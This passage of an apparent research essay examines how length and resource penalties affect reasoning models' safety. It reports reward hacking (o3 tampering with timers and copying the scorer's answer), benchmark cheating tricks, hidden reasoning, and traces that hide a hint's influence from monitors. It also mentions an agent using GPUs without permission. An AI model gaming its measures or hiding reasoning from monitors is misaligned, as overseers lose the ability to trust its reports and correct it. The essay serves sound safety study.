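Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker can benefit from getting a model to reason less. A length penalty also pushes a model to reason less, though for a different purpose. But at every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. The researchers suspect that the model had got stuck in unproductive loops in those cases. Training that removed only those loops might save money and make a model harder to attack.

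Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise with 12 open models. They stopped each trace at a limit between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and prompted the model to continue if it finished early. At the lowest limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of unauthorized instructions in its input and protected a secret in about 60% of cases. At the highest, those figures were about 75% and 80%. But refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, the model that lost ten points under L1, refused about 70% of them at every limit.

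These results count only the final answer. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues also counted what appeared in the reasoning, longer traces made the models less secure. A model that eventually refuses may already have written out the secret or the dangerous instructions. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

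If p is one in 10,000, this is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. In the tests, a 14-billion-parameter model's traces were free of unauthorized instructions about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20 to 40 points.

The risk from a longer reasoning trace depends on who can read it and what they want from it. An attacker who wants a secret can copy it from the trace, but one who wants to change the final answer gains little from stray text there. A developer can hide traces from users and still monitor them, but this doesn't remove the problem for agents that call tools while they reason. A model that reasons less is safer when an attacker could read secrets in its trace or when it can call tools while reasoning. In a simulation of a tool-calling agent, security fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning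 limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, hypothesize that extra computation helps a model more when the components of an attack resemble what the model saw in training. This would explain why it helps some models much more than others. A model can use the extra reasoning to apply its rules only if it can make sense of the input.

The researchers tested this mainly on models that interpret images. On images altered to mislead them, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a model with extensive training on such images from 62% to 73%. A much larger model without this training went from 27.0% to 27.5%. On unaltered images, most models gained about ten points from reasoning, with or without the training. If the same pattern holds for text, a length penalty would remove the most protection from models already trained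 to resist attacks, and very little from models without that training.

### Memory savings and failed attempts

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by compressing it. They can store its weights with fewer digits (quantization), delete some of them (pruning), or keep less information in memory about the text the model has already processed (cache compression). These methods remove precision or memory directly, without rewarding the model for using less, whereas under a length penalty a model learns which work it can skip without lowering its score. Any resulting loss of safety is therefore damage from the compression rather than an objective backfiring.

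*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to three reasoning models and used a six-point scale to rate how harmful their responses to attacks were. Two of the models seemed to become safer. With one form of cache compression, an 8-billion-parameter model's average harm rating fell from 2.92 to 0.78 on one set of attacks. But its score on AIME problems also fell, from 46.7% to 20.0%.

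Yang and colleagues then divided the harmless responses into refusals and failed attempts. Compression rarely produced more refusals. Under cache compression, refusals became less common and failed attempts much more common, so the models were still answering the attacker, but badly. The exception was QwQ-32B, where quantization and pruning raised harm ratings in most cases. They also raised its score on a standard set of maths problems, which fits the view that harm ratings rise with a model's ability.

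A botched answer can also count as safe on HarmBench, so a higher score may not mean more refusals. Botched answers probably don't explain the paired-answer method's strong result on the DeepSeek-trained model, because the model's truthfulness and multilingual accuracy also rose, but a count of refusals would be better evidence.

### Lost deliberation or damage from retraining

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons why shortening a model's reasoning might make the model less safe. The shorter reasoning may leave out the part where the model considered possible harm. Or the retraining itself may do the damage, because training for brevity changes the weights that safe behaviour depends on, whether or not the removed text mattered. They leave testing between these explanations to future work.

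For simple refusals, the evidence points to retraining, rather than shorter reasoning, as the cause of the damage. When Wu, Xiang and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning to 100 tokens without changing its weights, it kept refusing at the same rate, although they used a different set of harmful requests from HarmBench. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that whether four open models would refuse was largely determined before they wrote any reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time.

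Ri and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off, and 70% to 97% of prompts led to the same decision either way. Reasoning tended to make three of the models, including Qwen3-8B, comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Some reasoning traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards help, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final response. The rest usually moved the response in the direction the text indicated, so real deliberation occurs but is rare.

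Zeng and colleagues' own data also give reason to doubt that safeguards weaken because models deliberate less. They tested several models made by merging, which combines the weights of existing models. Two of them used almost the same number of tokens on harmful requests, 438 and 439, but one gave safe responses 75.2% of the time and the other 64.0%. Thinkless lowered a small model's truthfulness on unanswerable questions from 53.2% to 36.4%, even though its reasoning traces on those questions became longer.

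Training a model to reason more can do similar damage. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the chat models they came from. Models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one resisted 20% of harmful prompts, while the originals resisted 80%. Larger changes in a model's behaviour often went with larger losses. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies the same kind of damage using 10,000 training examples with no harmful content.

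Some results fit neither explanation. Adding "Be concise." to the prompt changed none of Qwen3-8B's weights and made its output on harmful requests longer, yet the share of safe responses fell by 5.8 points. The drop may be due to chance, since it did not appear on two smaller models. *SafeChain* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 models were safest when forced to skip their reasoning, but were also safer than usual when forced to reason for longer.

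Reducing a model's reasoning more plausibly weakens its safeguards when it has to apply a clear rule while someone tries to talk it out of doing so. Zaremba and colleagues and Wu, Xiang and colleagues both found large benefits from reasoning in that situation, without retraining. A length penalty could therefore make a model easier to manipulate without affecting its ordinary refusals, and a test that used only direct harmful requests would miss this.

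An experiment could separate the two causes by training a copy of a model with a length penalty, then varying the reasoning and the weights independently.

| Test | Result if deliberation was lost | Result if retraining did the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the original model's traces to the trained copy's length | Safety falls to the copy's level | Safety hardly changes |
| Have the trained copy answer from the original model's traces | Safety recovers | Safety stays low |
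| Train a second copy on the same problems without the length penalty | Safety hardly changes | Safety falls by a similar amount |

The second test matters because length is a poor measure of deliberation. A trained copy forced to write more might only repeat its calculations, while the original model's traces would include any thoughts about harm that the copy had learned to leave out. In the third test, the two copies' weights would need to differ from the original's by the same amount, since training with a length penalty may change the weights more than the same training without one. Each test should also cover both direct harmful requests and attempts at manipulation, because the cause may differ between them.

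How a developer should respond depends on what weakens the safeguards. If retraining does the damage, adding examples of good refusals to the training might prevent it, and the model could keep its short reasoning traces. If the model needs to deliberate, the length penalty has to allow enough reasoning on risky requests. A third option is for the model to make the safety decision before it starts reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to do this and reports that they refuse most harmful requests while turning away relatively few ordinary ones. A length penalty on the reasoning would then affect less of the safety decision, although any further training could still damage it.

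## Hidden work and false cost readings

An agent can hide work, as in Plan D of the database example, by doing it where it isn't measured or by handing a search to a helper whose work isn't counted. It can also alter the meter to show a false number. Metering more machines would capture the helper's work, but it wouldn't correct a false reading from a clock that the agent controls.

A length penalty can also teach a model to leave its reasons out of its reasoning trace, because stating them uses tokens. This is a separate problem from hidden work, since the model really has written less. The token count is correct and no resource use is hidden, but the trace becomes less useful to anyone who wants to know why the model gave its answer.

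### Altered timers

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, gives the clearest example of a false reading. METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). o3's program seemed to run almost infinitely fast, but it searched the running scoring code for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. It also switched off synchronization, which makes the main processor wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. The timer is inaccurate without this wait because a GPU works separately from the main processor.

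METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. The rate may be higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function there, although those tasks may also have been harder. Both rates include every kind of cheating, such as rewriting the tests, so they don't measure how often o3 altered a timer. METR also thinks it missed some cases.

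Misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the kernel result. When METR asked o3 whether its plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, speeding up a training script, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. People who did METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. A simpler source of false readings was that people occasionally started their clocks late.

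These tasks differ from a resource penalty in two ways. The timer measured the program o3 wrote, not o3's own thinking. METR's scores also weren't used to train o3, so METR infers that the model had learned to cheat during earlier training. But o3 did alter a timer it had access to when a lower reading would improve its score, and a model under a resource penalty could have the same incentive.

### Work outside the timed window

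*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026) reports that when NVIDIA had AI agents speed up 235 GPU programs, checks flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for cheating. The agents used several tricks, most of which did not tamper with the timer.

| Trick | What happens to the work | What the timer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Run the work in a channel the timer doesn't record | The program does all of it | Only part of the time |
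| Return a placeholder that calculates the result when the checker reads it | The program does it after timing ends | Only part of the time |
| Calculate the result once, then return a stored copy | The program does it once and skips the repeats | The true time for copying |
| Replace the timing function | It may or may not happen | A false number |
| Calculate with fewer digits, then convert the result | The program does less | The true time for a less precise program |

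Of these methods, only replacing the timing function makes the timer itself give a false reading. With an unrecorded channel or a placeholder, the timer works properly, but the calculation happens outside the period or place it covers. Using fewer digits is a real saving, and Lin and colleagues allow it on some problems if the result is accurate enough.

Storing a result helps only when the same input comes up again, as it may in a benchmark that times a program repeatedly. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups of more than 1,000 times in some early runs. After computing the output once, a program could return the stored copy and still pass the correctness check, but this would not make it faster for a user with new data.

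A physical limit can expose some of these readings. For each program, Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest time the hardware could take:

shortest time = max(calculations ÷ calculations per second, data moved ÷ data per second)

For one program, the formula gives 0.06 milliseconds, so a reading of 0.01 milliseconds would prompt an inspection. That reading might still be accurate, because the formula ignores shortcuts that depend on the particular numbers in the data. An altered timer that showed 0.07 milliseconds would not prompt an inspection.

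Another approach is to measure the program twice. *SpecBench* (2026), which includes 43 GPU tasks, counts a program as a hack if it beats the original on the measurement the agent can see but not on a private one. This would catch a false timer, but it also catches programs that an agent has tuned too closely to the public test, so the hack rate does not measure tampering alone. *CANN Bench* (2026) includes defences against altered timers and work outside the measured window in its rules, which suggests that benchmark designers now expect both.

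### Reasoning outside the trace

There is less evidence that language models move their own reasoning to where a penalty doesn't apply. The best example comes from hybrid reasoning models, which can either write a reasoning trace or answer directly. To save tokens, some developers give a higher reward for a correct direct answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained this way often put their reasoning inside the "direct" answer.

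One such training method, AutoThink, gives 1 point for a correct answer with a reasoning trace and 2 for a correct answer without one. A wrong answer scores 0 with a trace and −1 without. A response counts as having no trace if it opens with the marker that normally ends the reasoning section, whatever comes next. Suppose a model that reasons at length is right 90% of the time. If it reasons in the trace, it averages 0.9 points. If it writes the closing marker first and then reasons in the answer, it averages 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 points for the same amount of reasoning.

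Gan and colleagues compared the length of responses with and without a trace on 2024 AIME problems. All the models in the table started from the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Tokens in "direct" answers | Tokens in answers with a trace | Share of answers labelled direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoThink, first stage | 10,845 | 11,976 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, third stage | 4,537 | 10,655 | 13.3% |
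| AdaptThink, same cap for every question | 4,076 | 11,137 | 44.2% |
| Gan and colleagues, separate cap for each question | 995 | 8,633 | 1.7% |

After AutoThink's first stage, the supposedly direct answers were 91% as long as the ones with a trace, so the label was nearly useless as a measure of token use. The training still cut the average response on these problems from 16,865 tokens to 11,701, but a developer who counted traces instead of tokens would have thought the reduction was much larger.

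Gan and colleagues cap a direct answer at twice the average length of what the model writes for the same question after its reasoning trace, when it is only presenting the solution. If those solutions average 450 tokens, the cap is 900, and a longer direct answer scores −2 even if it is correct. With this cap, words that suggest reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", appeared in fewer than 10% of direct answers. With the loophole closed, average length across five sets of maths problems still fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893, and accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%.

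*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by MacDermott and colleagues in which models penalized for word count learned to reason in Chinese. They probably did so because Chinese has no spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would count a whole sentence as one word.

Arora and Zanette avoid both problems by counting every token in the response, including the answer. A model then gains nothing by moving its reasoning from the trace to the answer, and the count still includes Chinese text. The model could hide work only outside the response, such as in a helper's output or in tool calls that the counter omits. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, found that leading models can still reason in a tool call when their built-in reasoning is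 off or at its lowest setting, but their experiment did not penalize resource use. None of these studies shows that penalizing tokens pushes a model's reasoning into tool calls or code comments.

ROME, an agent trained by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, used GPUs without permission during training. The researchers don't attribute this to a penalty on the agent's resource use, so the incident isn't evidence that such penalties backfire.

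### Staff ceilings and contractors

Governments can create a similar gap when they limit the number of people they employ. In the United States, the Federal Workforce Restructuring Act of 1994 limited federal agencies to a total of 2,084,600 full-time-equivalent positions that year and lowered the limit in steps to 1,882,300 by 1999. The limit didn't count people who worked for federal contractors, so an agency could get under its ceiling by paying a company to do the same work.

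Congress anticipated this, so the Act required the president to make sure that the cuts didn't lead to more service contracts, unless a cost comparison showed that a contract would save money. The political scientist Paul Light later estimated that federal contracts supported about 4.4 million jobs in 1999 and 5.2 million in 2002, while the civil service stayed at roughly 1.8 million. Light argued that pressure to keep the official headcount low encouraged agencies to use contractors.

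The figures don't show how much of the growth the ceilings caused. Contract jobs fell during the 1990s, when defence spending shrank after the Cold War, and the later rise came after the Act's limits ended. Contracts appear in the budget, so the money wasn't hidden. But anyone who judged the government's size by the number of federal employees would have missed most of the people working for it.

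### When a trace leaves out the reason

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace may detect that something improper influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to a question and checking whether the trace reveals its influence. A length penalty might lead the model to omit the sentence that reveals the influence, since a model can follow a hint without mentioning it.

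Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models on maths problems under three kinds of length pressure: a cap, a target length stated in the prompt, and a penalty for being longer than other answers to the same question. They then tested the models on 150 medical questions that included a hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. A second model, the monitor, read only the trace and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score rises when the monitor detects real influence and falls when it reports influence that wasn't there.

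Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less on this score, but training with the lowest target length, 512 tokens, lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models. On Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The shortened traces hid the hint's influence in two ways. With the 512-token target, the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the hint in 40% of the responses that gave the hinted answer, compared with 6% for the original model. In one example, both versions chose the wrong drug after reading a hint that doctors usually choose it. The original model gave the hint as its reason, while the trained model gave only a clinical argument. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached by itself, and the share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%.

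Short traces did not always hide outside influence. In another test, the models received a user's political or personal preferences before giving advice. No trained model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by describing the user and relating the answer to their views. Acknowledging a preference may take only one sentence, which fits even in a short trace.

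How much a model's traces were shortened predicted its losses on medical questions better than their final length did. With the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after training with a cap, yet Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose one safe minimum length for every model.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

In another 2026 experiment, by the two researchers who had found the spelling shortcut in Qwen3-4B, length penalties made traces more faithful, meaning that they more often stated what had driven the answer. The researchers used Arora and Zanette's penalty and gave models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. They looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and counted a trace as faithful if it used the hint as a reason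 for the answer.

Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty on both Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Short traces can be more faithful to begin with, so the researchers calculated how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its traces had the same mix of lengths as the trained model's. At the strongest penalty, shorter traces accounted for about 41% of the increase, and the researchers did not find a convincing explanation for the other 59%.

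Arora and Zanette reported that their penalty made traces less faithful. They had searched traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", so any trace that mentioned the hint counted as faithful. Two other researchers later largely reproduced this result. But when they used a language model to check whether the answer depended on the hint, faithfulness rose on the same trained models.

A model might note the professor's opinion in its trace and then write that it must reason independently. If it switches to the professor's answer anyway, it has mentioned the hint but denied its influence. Suppose that before training, the model mentions the hint in 60 of 100 traces and admits relying on it in 20 of those. After training, it mentions the hint in 45 and admits relying on it in 30. Faithfulness has fallen from 60% to 45% if it only requires mentioning the hint, but risen from 20% to 30%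 if it requires admitting reliance on it.

| Experiment | Models | Length pressure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B and 7B | Penalty on longer correct answers | Trace mentions the hint | Faithfulness falls |
| Later check of the same models | DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B and 7B | Same penalty | Answer depends on the hint, according to the trace | Faithfulness rises |
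| Two researchers' own training | Qwen3-4B and Nemotron, 8B | Same penalty | Answer depends on the hint, according to the trace | Faithfulness rises |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B | Cap, target length or comparison with other answers | Monitor detects the hint's influence | Mostly small losses, with large ones at the 512-token target on medical hints |

The relevant definition depends on what the monitor does. If any mention of a suspicious hint sends the answer to a human reviewer, fewer mentions weaken oversight even when more traces contain an admission of relying on the hint. If the monitor has to identify what caused the answer, a mention followed by a false denial may lead to the wrong conclusion.

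The definitions don't fully reconcile the 2026 results, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a trace revealed the hint's influence. The type of penalty may explain more. A 512-token target applies even when an honest explanation needs more tokens, whereas Arora and Zanette's penalty only compares correct answers with each other. The amount of shortening alone doesn't explain the difference, since the two researchers cut Qwen3-4B's output by as much as 85% and did not find the loss that the 512-token target caused. They also used general questions instead of medical ones. A direct comparison would train two copies of one model, each with a different penalty, and apply both tests to each copy using the same hints.

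The two researchers also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had significantly influenced them, phrasing the question in two opposite ways to allow for a tendency to answer yes or no. When the original trace had mentioned the hint, the models trained with a length penalty were more likely to acknowledge its influence. This was still true when they answered from a trace written by the original model, so differences between the traces don't fully explain the result.

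### When the answers become less predictable

A trace can also help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use this as their measure of faithfulness. Other models try to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, first without its original trace and then with it:

faithfulness = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

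If the trace raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, it has provided 14 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 35%. By this measure, faithfulness fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and length pressure. On Qwen3-4B, the penalty for being longer than other answers cut traces by 75% and lowered faithfulness from 32.7% to 23.0%. On Qwen3-8B, the same penalty cut traces by 65% but raised faithfulness from 29.8% to 33.1%.

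Most of the losses came from the models answering less consistently under length pressure, which restoring the missing text would not have fixed. In a test on diabetes records, the original Olmo3-7B relied mainly on glucose levels and gave the same answer to the same question 99.4% of the time. After training with a 1,000-token target, consistency fell to 83.5% and faithfulness fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model still described glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose levels reliably.

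Traces became less informative in some cases where the related question changed the model's answer, reducing observers' accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 combinations. Observers who most need to know what would change a decision may therefore lose more accuracy than the overall score shows.

### Brevity and hidden messages

A more speculative worry is that a length penalty might make it easier for a model to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A model that has learned to pack more meaning into fewer tokens might also learn to encode a message in its word choices, for example by using one synonym instead of another. A monitor could then read every word and still miss the message.

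The opposing argument is that long traces leave more room for hidden messages. If a model can hide an average of b bits in each token, a trace of L tokens can hide b × L bits. At 0.01 bits per token, a 10,000-token trace can hide 100 bits. Cutting the trace to 2,000 tokens reduces this to 20 bits, so the model would have to hide five times as much in each token to make up the difference. A long trace also contains more filler, which the model can vary without changing the apparent meaning.

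Which effect is larger depends on how much the penalty raises b, which the experiments with hints don't measure. They test whether a trace reveals an influence, not whether it contains a code. There is some evidence that terse reasoning can remain readable. With OpenAI's help, METR ran a classifier on o3's reasoning traces from 2,752 requests and read those it flagged. The traces were terse and often not in complete sentences, but METR's staff could still recognize the plans to cheat.

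## Costs passed on to other people

An agent can reduce its measured resource use by shifting the burden to a customer, a patient or a colleague. The measurement is accurate for the agent but leaves out the burden on other people. Economists studied this problem in workplaces and public services long before developers trained language models to save tokens.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

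*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person is better off when any attribute rises. Once the limited resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot keeps increasing its objective for as long as it can.

Suppose there are two attributes, the agent's savings (x) and its users' free time (y). Their total value is x + y, and resources limit them to x² + y² ≤ 100, a two-attribute version of the limit in one of the paper's examples. The agent starts at x = 6 and y = 8, and its objective includes only x.

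| Agent's savings | Users' free time | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first savings are worthwhile because users lose slightly less than the agent gains, so someone who checked the results early would have seen the total go up. Beyond 7.07, users lose more than the agent gains, and the agent's last unit of savings takes 4.36 units of their time.

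Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its lowest possible level. If any free time were left, the agent could trade a little of it for more savings, and only the savings would count toward its objective. The result isn't always disastrous. In this example, the total falls by only 4 because free time can't go below zero.

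Their second theorem is that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and the trade-offs eventually become bad enough. Suppose each unit the agent saves is worth 10, but other people lose 1 from the first, 2 from the second, 4 from the third, and so on. After four units, the agent has saved 40 and others have lost 15. After six, the figures are 60 and 63, and after ten they are 100 and 1,023.

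The theorems describe an agent that optimizes to the limit, so they don't predict how much harm a real agent will do before it stops. They also allow for harmless savings. If the agent starts at x = 3 and y = 4, it is using only a quarter of the available resources. It can raise its savings, x, to 9.17 without taking any of its users' time, raising the total from 7 to 13.17. Much of the text that length penalties remove is waste of this kind. The agent gains from taking users' time only once the waste is gone.

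Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can avoid the loss by making the robot keep the omitted attributes constant, or by updating its objective as it works. In the two-attribute example, the person would switch the objective from savings to free time at about 7.07. Updating works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

### Workers with one measured task

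Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, ask why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could measure output well and workers would respond to a bonus. They argue that a job usually includes several tasks, and a bonus for the measurable one draws workers' attention away from the others.

Suppose a machine operator on a fixed wage works eight hours a day, five on production and three on maintenance. An hour of production is worth £30 to the employer and an hour of maintenance £40, so the day is worth £270. The employer can count the parts produced but can't easily tell whether someone has looked after the machine. If the employer pays a bonus for each part, the operator spends all eight hours on production. Measured output rises by 60%, but the value of the day falls to £240. The bonus would benefit the employer only if it persuaded the operator to work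 more than one extra hour and the gain over £270 exceeded the bonus.

The argument depends on the tasks competing for the operator's time. If a well-kept machine made more parts the same day, the bonus would encourage maintenance too. The argument also assumes that people do some useful work without a bonus, as most employees do. One remedy in the paper is to split the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

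A length penalty rewards a model for saving tokens, much as a bonus rewards a worker for one measurable task. Removing the penalty is like paying a fixed wage, and may be better when the reward can't measure the quality of the work the model skips to save tokens.

### Contractors who keep what they save

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should hire a contractor instead of using its own employees. The contractor receives an agreed price and keeps whatever it doesn't spend, but the contract can't specify every aspect of quality. This gives the contractor a stronger incentive than an employee to improve the service and to cut its cost. The contractor typically cuts too much because it ignores the harm to aspects of quality the contract doesn't cover.

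Suppose a contractor who puts effort worth e into cutting costs saves 4√e, and that each pound saved destroys q pounds' worth of unspecified quality. The contractor chooses e to maximize 4√e − e, which gives e = 4. It saves 8 at an effort of 4 and keeps the difference. The public loses 8q in quality, so the net value of the cuts to everyone is

8 − 4 − 8q = 4 − 8q

which is positive only if q is below one half. More generally, cuts do more harm than good when the quality lost is worth more than the saving minus the effort of achieving it.

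| Quality lost per pound saved (q) | Net value of the contractor's cuts | Net value of the best possible cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 0.25 |

An employee who keeps none of the savings might make no cuts, for a net value of 0. The contractor is therefore better than the employee in the first row and worse in the last. Even in the first row, the contractor cuts slightly too much, because it continues until another pound's worth of effort saves only a pound, and at that point any loss of quality makes the cut wasteful.

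An agent under a resource penalty has much the same incentive, because it loses less of its score when it uses fewer resources. The model doesn't determine how large q is in practice, which depends on the service.

### Hospitals on a fixed payment

In October 1983 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, stopped reimbursing hospitals for their costs and began paying a fixed amount per patient, based on the diagnosis. If a hospital discharged a patient two days early, it kept the money it saved, and the patient's family or a nursing home took over the care.

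*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) compared Medicare patients treated in 1981–82 with others treated in 1985–86. The study covered 14,012 patients, each with one of five serious conditions. The average stay fell by 24%. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but this figure is misleading because patients who leave sooner are more likely to die elsewhere. Deaths within 180 days of admission, adjusted for how sick patients were when they arrived, hardly changed, at 29.6% before and 29.0% after.

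*Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006), from the same research project, reports that the share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%, and that the number who went home unstable rose by 43%. *Hip Fracture Outcomes in People Age 50 and Over*, a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows that among patients with hip fractures, the unstable share rose from 9% to 17% for those who went home, but only from 26% to 27% for those who went to a nursing home. The additional burden therefore fell mainly on families.

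Patients discharged while unstable were more likely to die within 90 days than stable ones (16% compared with 10%). If instability caused the whole difference, 3 more unstable patients in every 100 would mean about two more deaths per 1,000 patients. That estimate is probably too high, because the sickest patients are more likely both to leave unstable and to die. Improvements in care over the same period could easily hide an effect of this size.

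The main weakness of the before-and-after design is that hospital care was already improving when Medicare changed its payments. The change took effect across the country at once, so the researchers had no control group. Their results rule out a large rise in deaths, but deaths might have fallen further under the old system. Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, also examined trends over time and different groups of hospitals. They concluded that the new system had not affected mortality but had made patients more likely to go home unstable.

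*The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* (Cutler, 1993) had a better comparison, because the new system cut the average price at some hospitals and raised it at others. Where prices fell, a greater share of deaths occurred in the hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference disappeared within one or two years. Some patients may therefore have died earlier than they otherwise would have, which would not show up in a count of deaths after two years. Cutler also found a rise in readmissions, but attributed it to changes in hospitals' accounting.

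Even the fall in the length of stay depended partly on which hospitals were counted. The usual figures cover short-stay hospitals, to which the fixed payments applied. Newhouse and Byrne (1988) included all Medicare patients in *Did Medicare's Prospective Payment System Cause Length of Stay to Fall?* and found that the average stay rose between 1981 and 1984, though by 1985 it was below its 1981 level. They also found that more patients were staying over 60 days. These findings are consistent with a shift of long-stay patients to hospitals and units that were exempt from the new system.

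Nursing homes also took on some of the work. Kahn and colleagues found that among patients who had been living at home, 4% more did not return there straight from hospital, and another 1% had prolonged nursing home stays. More people also died in nursing homes during the 1980s, but McMillan (1990) points out in *Trends and patterns in place of death for Medicare enrollees* that Medicare began covering hospice care for dying patients in the same year, which could also explain that shift.

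Fixed payments to hospitals don't always produce a large saving. Switzerland introduced them in 2012. *Association of the Swiss Diagnosis-Related Group Reimbursement System With Length of Stay* (Kutz, Gut and colleagues, 2019), a study of 2.4 million patients, found that stays were already getting shorter and did not shorten much faster after the change. Readmissions within 30 days rose, even though deaths in hospital fell.

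### Cheaper cleaning and MRSA

English hospitals began contracting out their cleaning in 1983 to save money. Poor cleaning can spread MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) uses data from 2010 to 2014 to compare 126 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run one or more hospitals. Of these, 51 used contractors and 75 employed their own cleaners.

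The researchers matched trusts by region, size and complexity, which left 92 for comparison. They estimated 1.34 MRSA bloodstream infections per 100,000 bed-days at trusts that used cleaning contractors and 1.05 at those that cleaned in-house. Contractors charged about £2,894 per bed each year, £236 less than the cost of in-house cleaning, and used about 5% fewer staff per bed. Staff at trusts with contractors were also slightly less likely to report that handwashing materials were always available.

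As a rough estimate, if every bed is occupied, 100,000 bed-days amount to 274 beds for a year, so outsourcing saves about £65,000 for 0.29 additional infections, or roughly £220,000 per infection. That saving could exceed the cost of treating one bloodstream infection. But the estimate leaves out milder MRSA cases, any deaths, and other infections, for which there were no comparable data. Toffolutti and colleagues say they lacked the data for a full economic comparison, so their results don't show whether the savings were worthwhile.

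The researchers also couldn't rule out that trusts with worse infection problems were more likely to outsource. Only four trusts in the original sample switched between contractors and their own staff, too few to compare infection rates before and after. Cleanliness scores from several years earlier showed no sign that the outsourcing trusts had been dirtier. A statistical model designed to correct for selection gave a similar estimate, 0.26 additional infections, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

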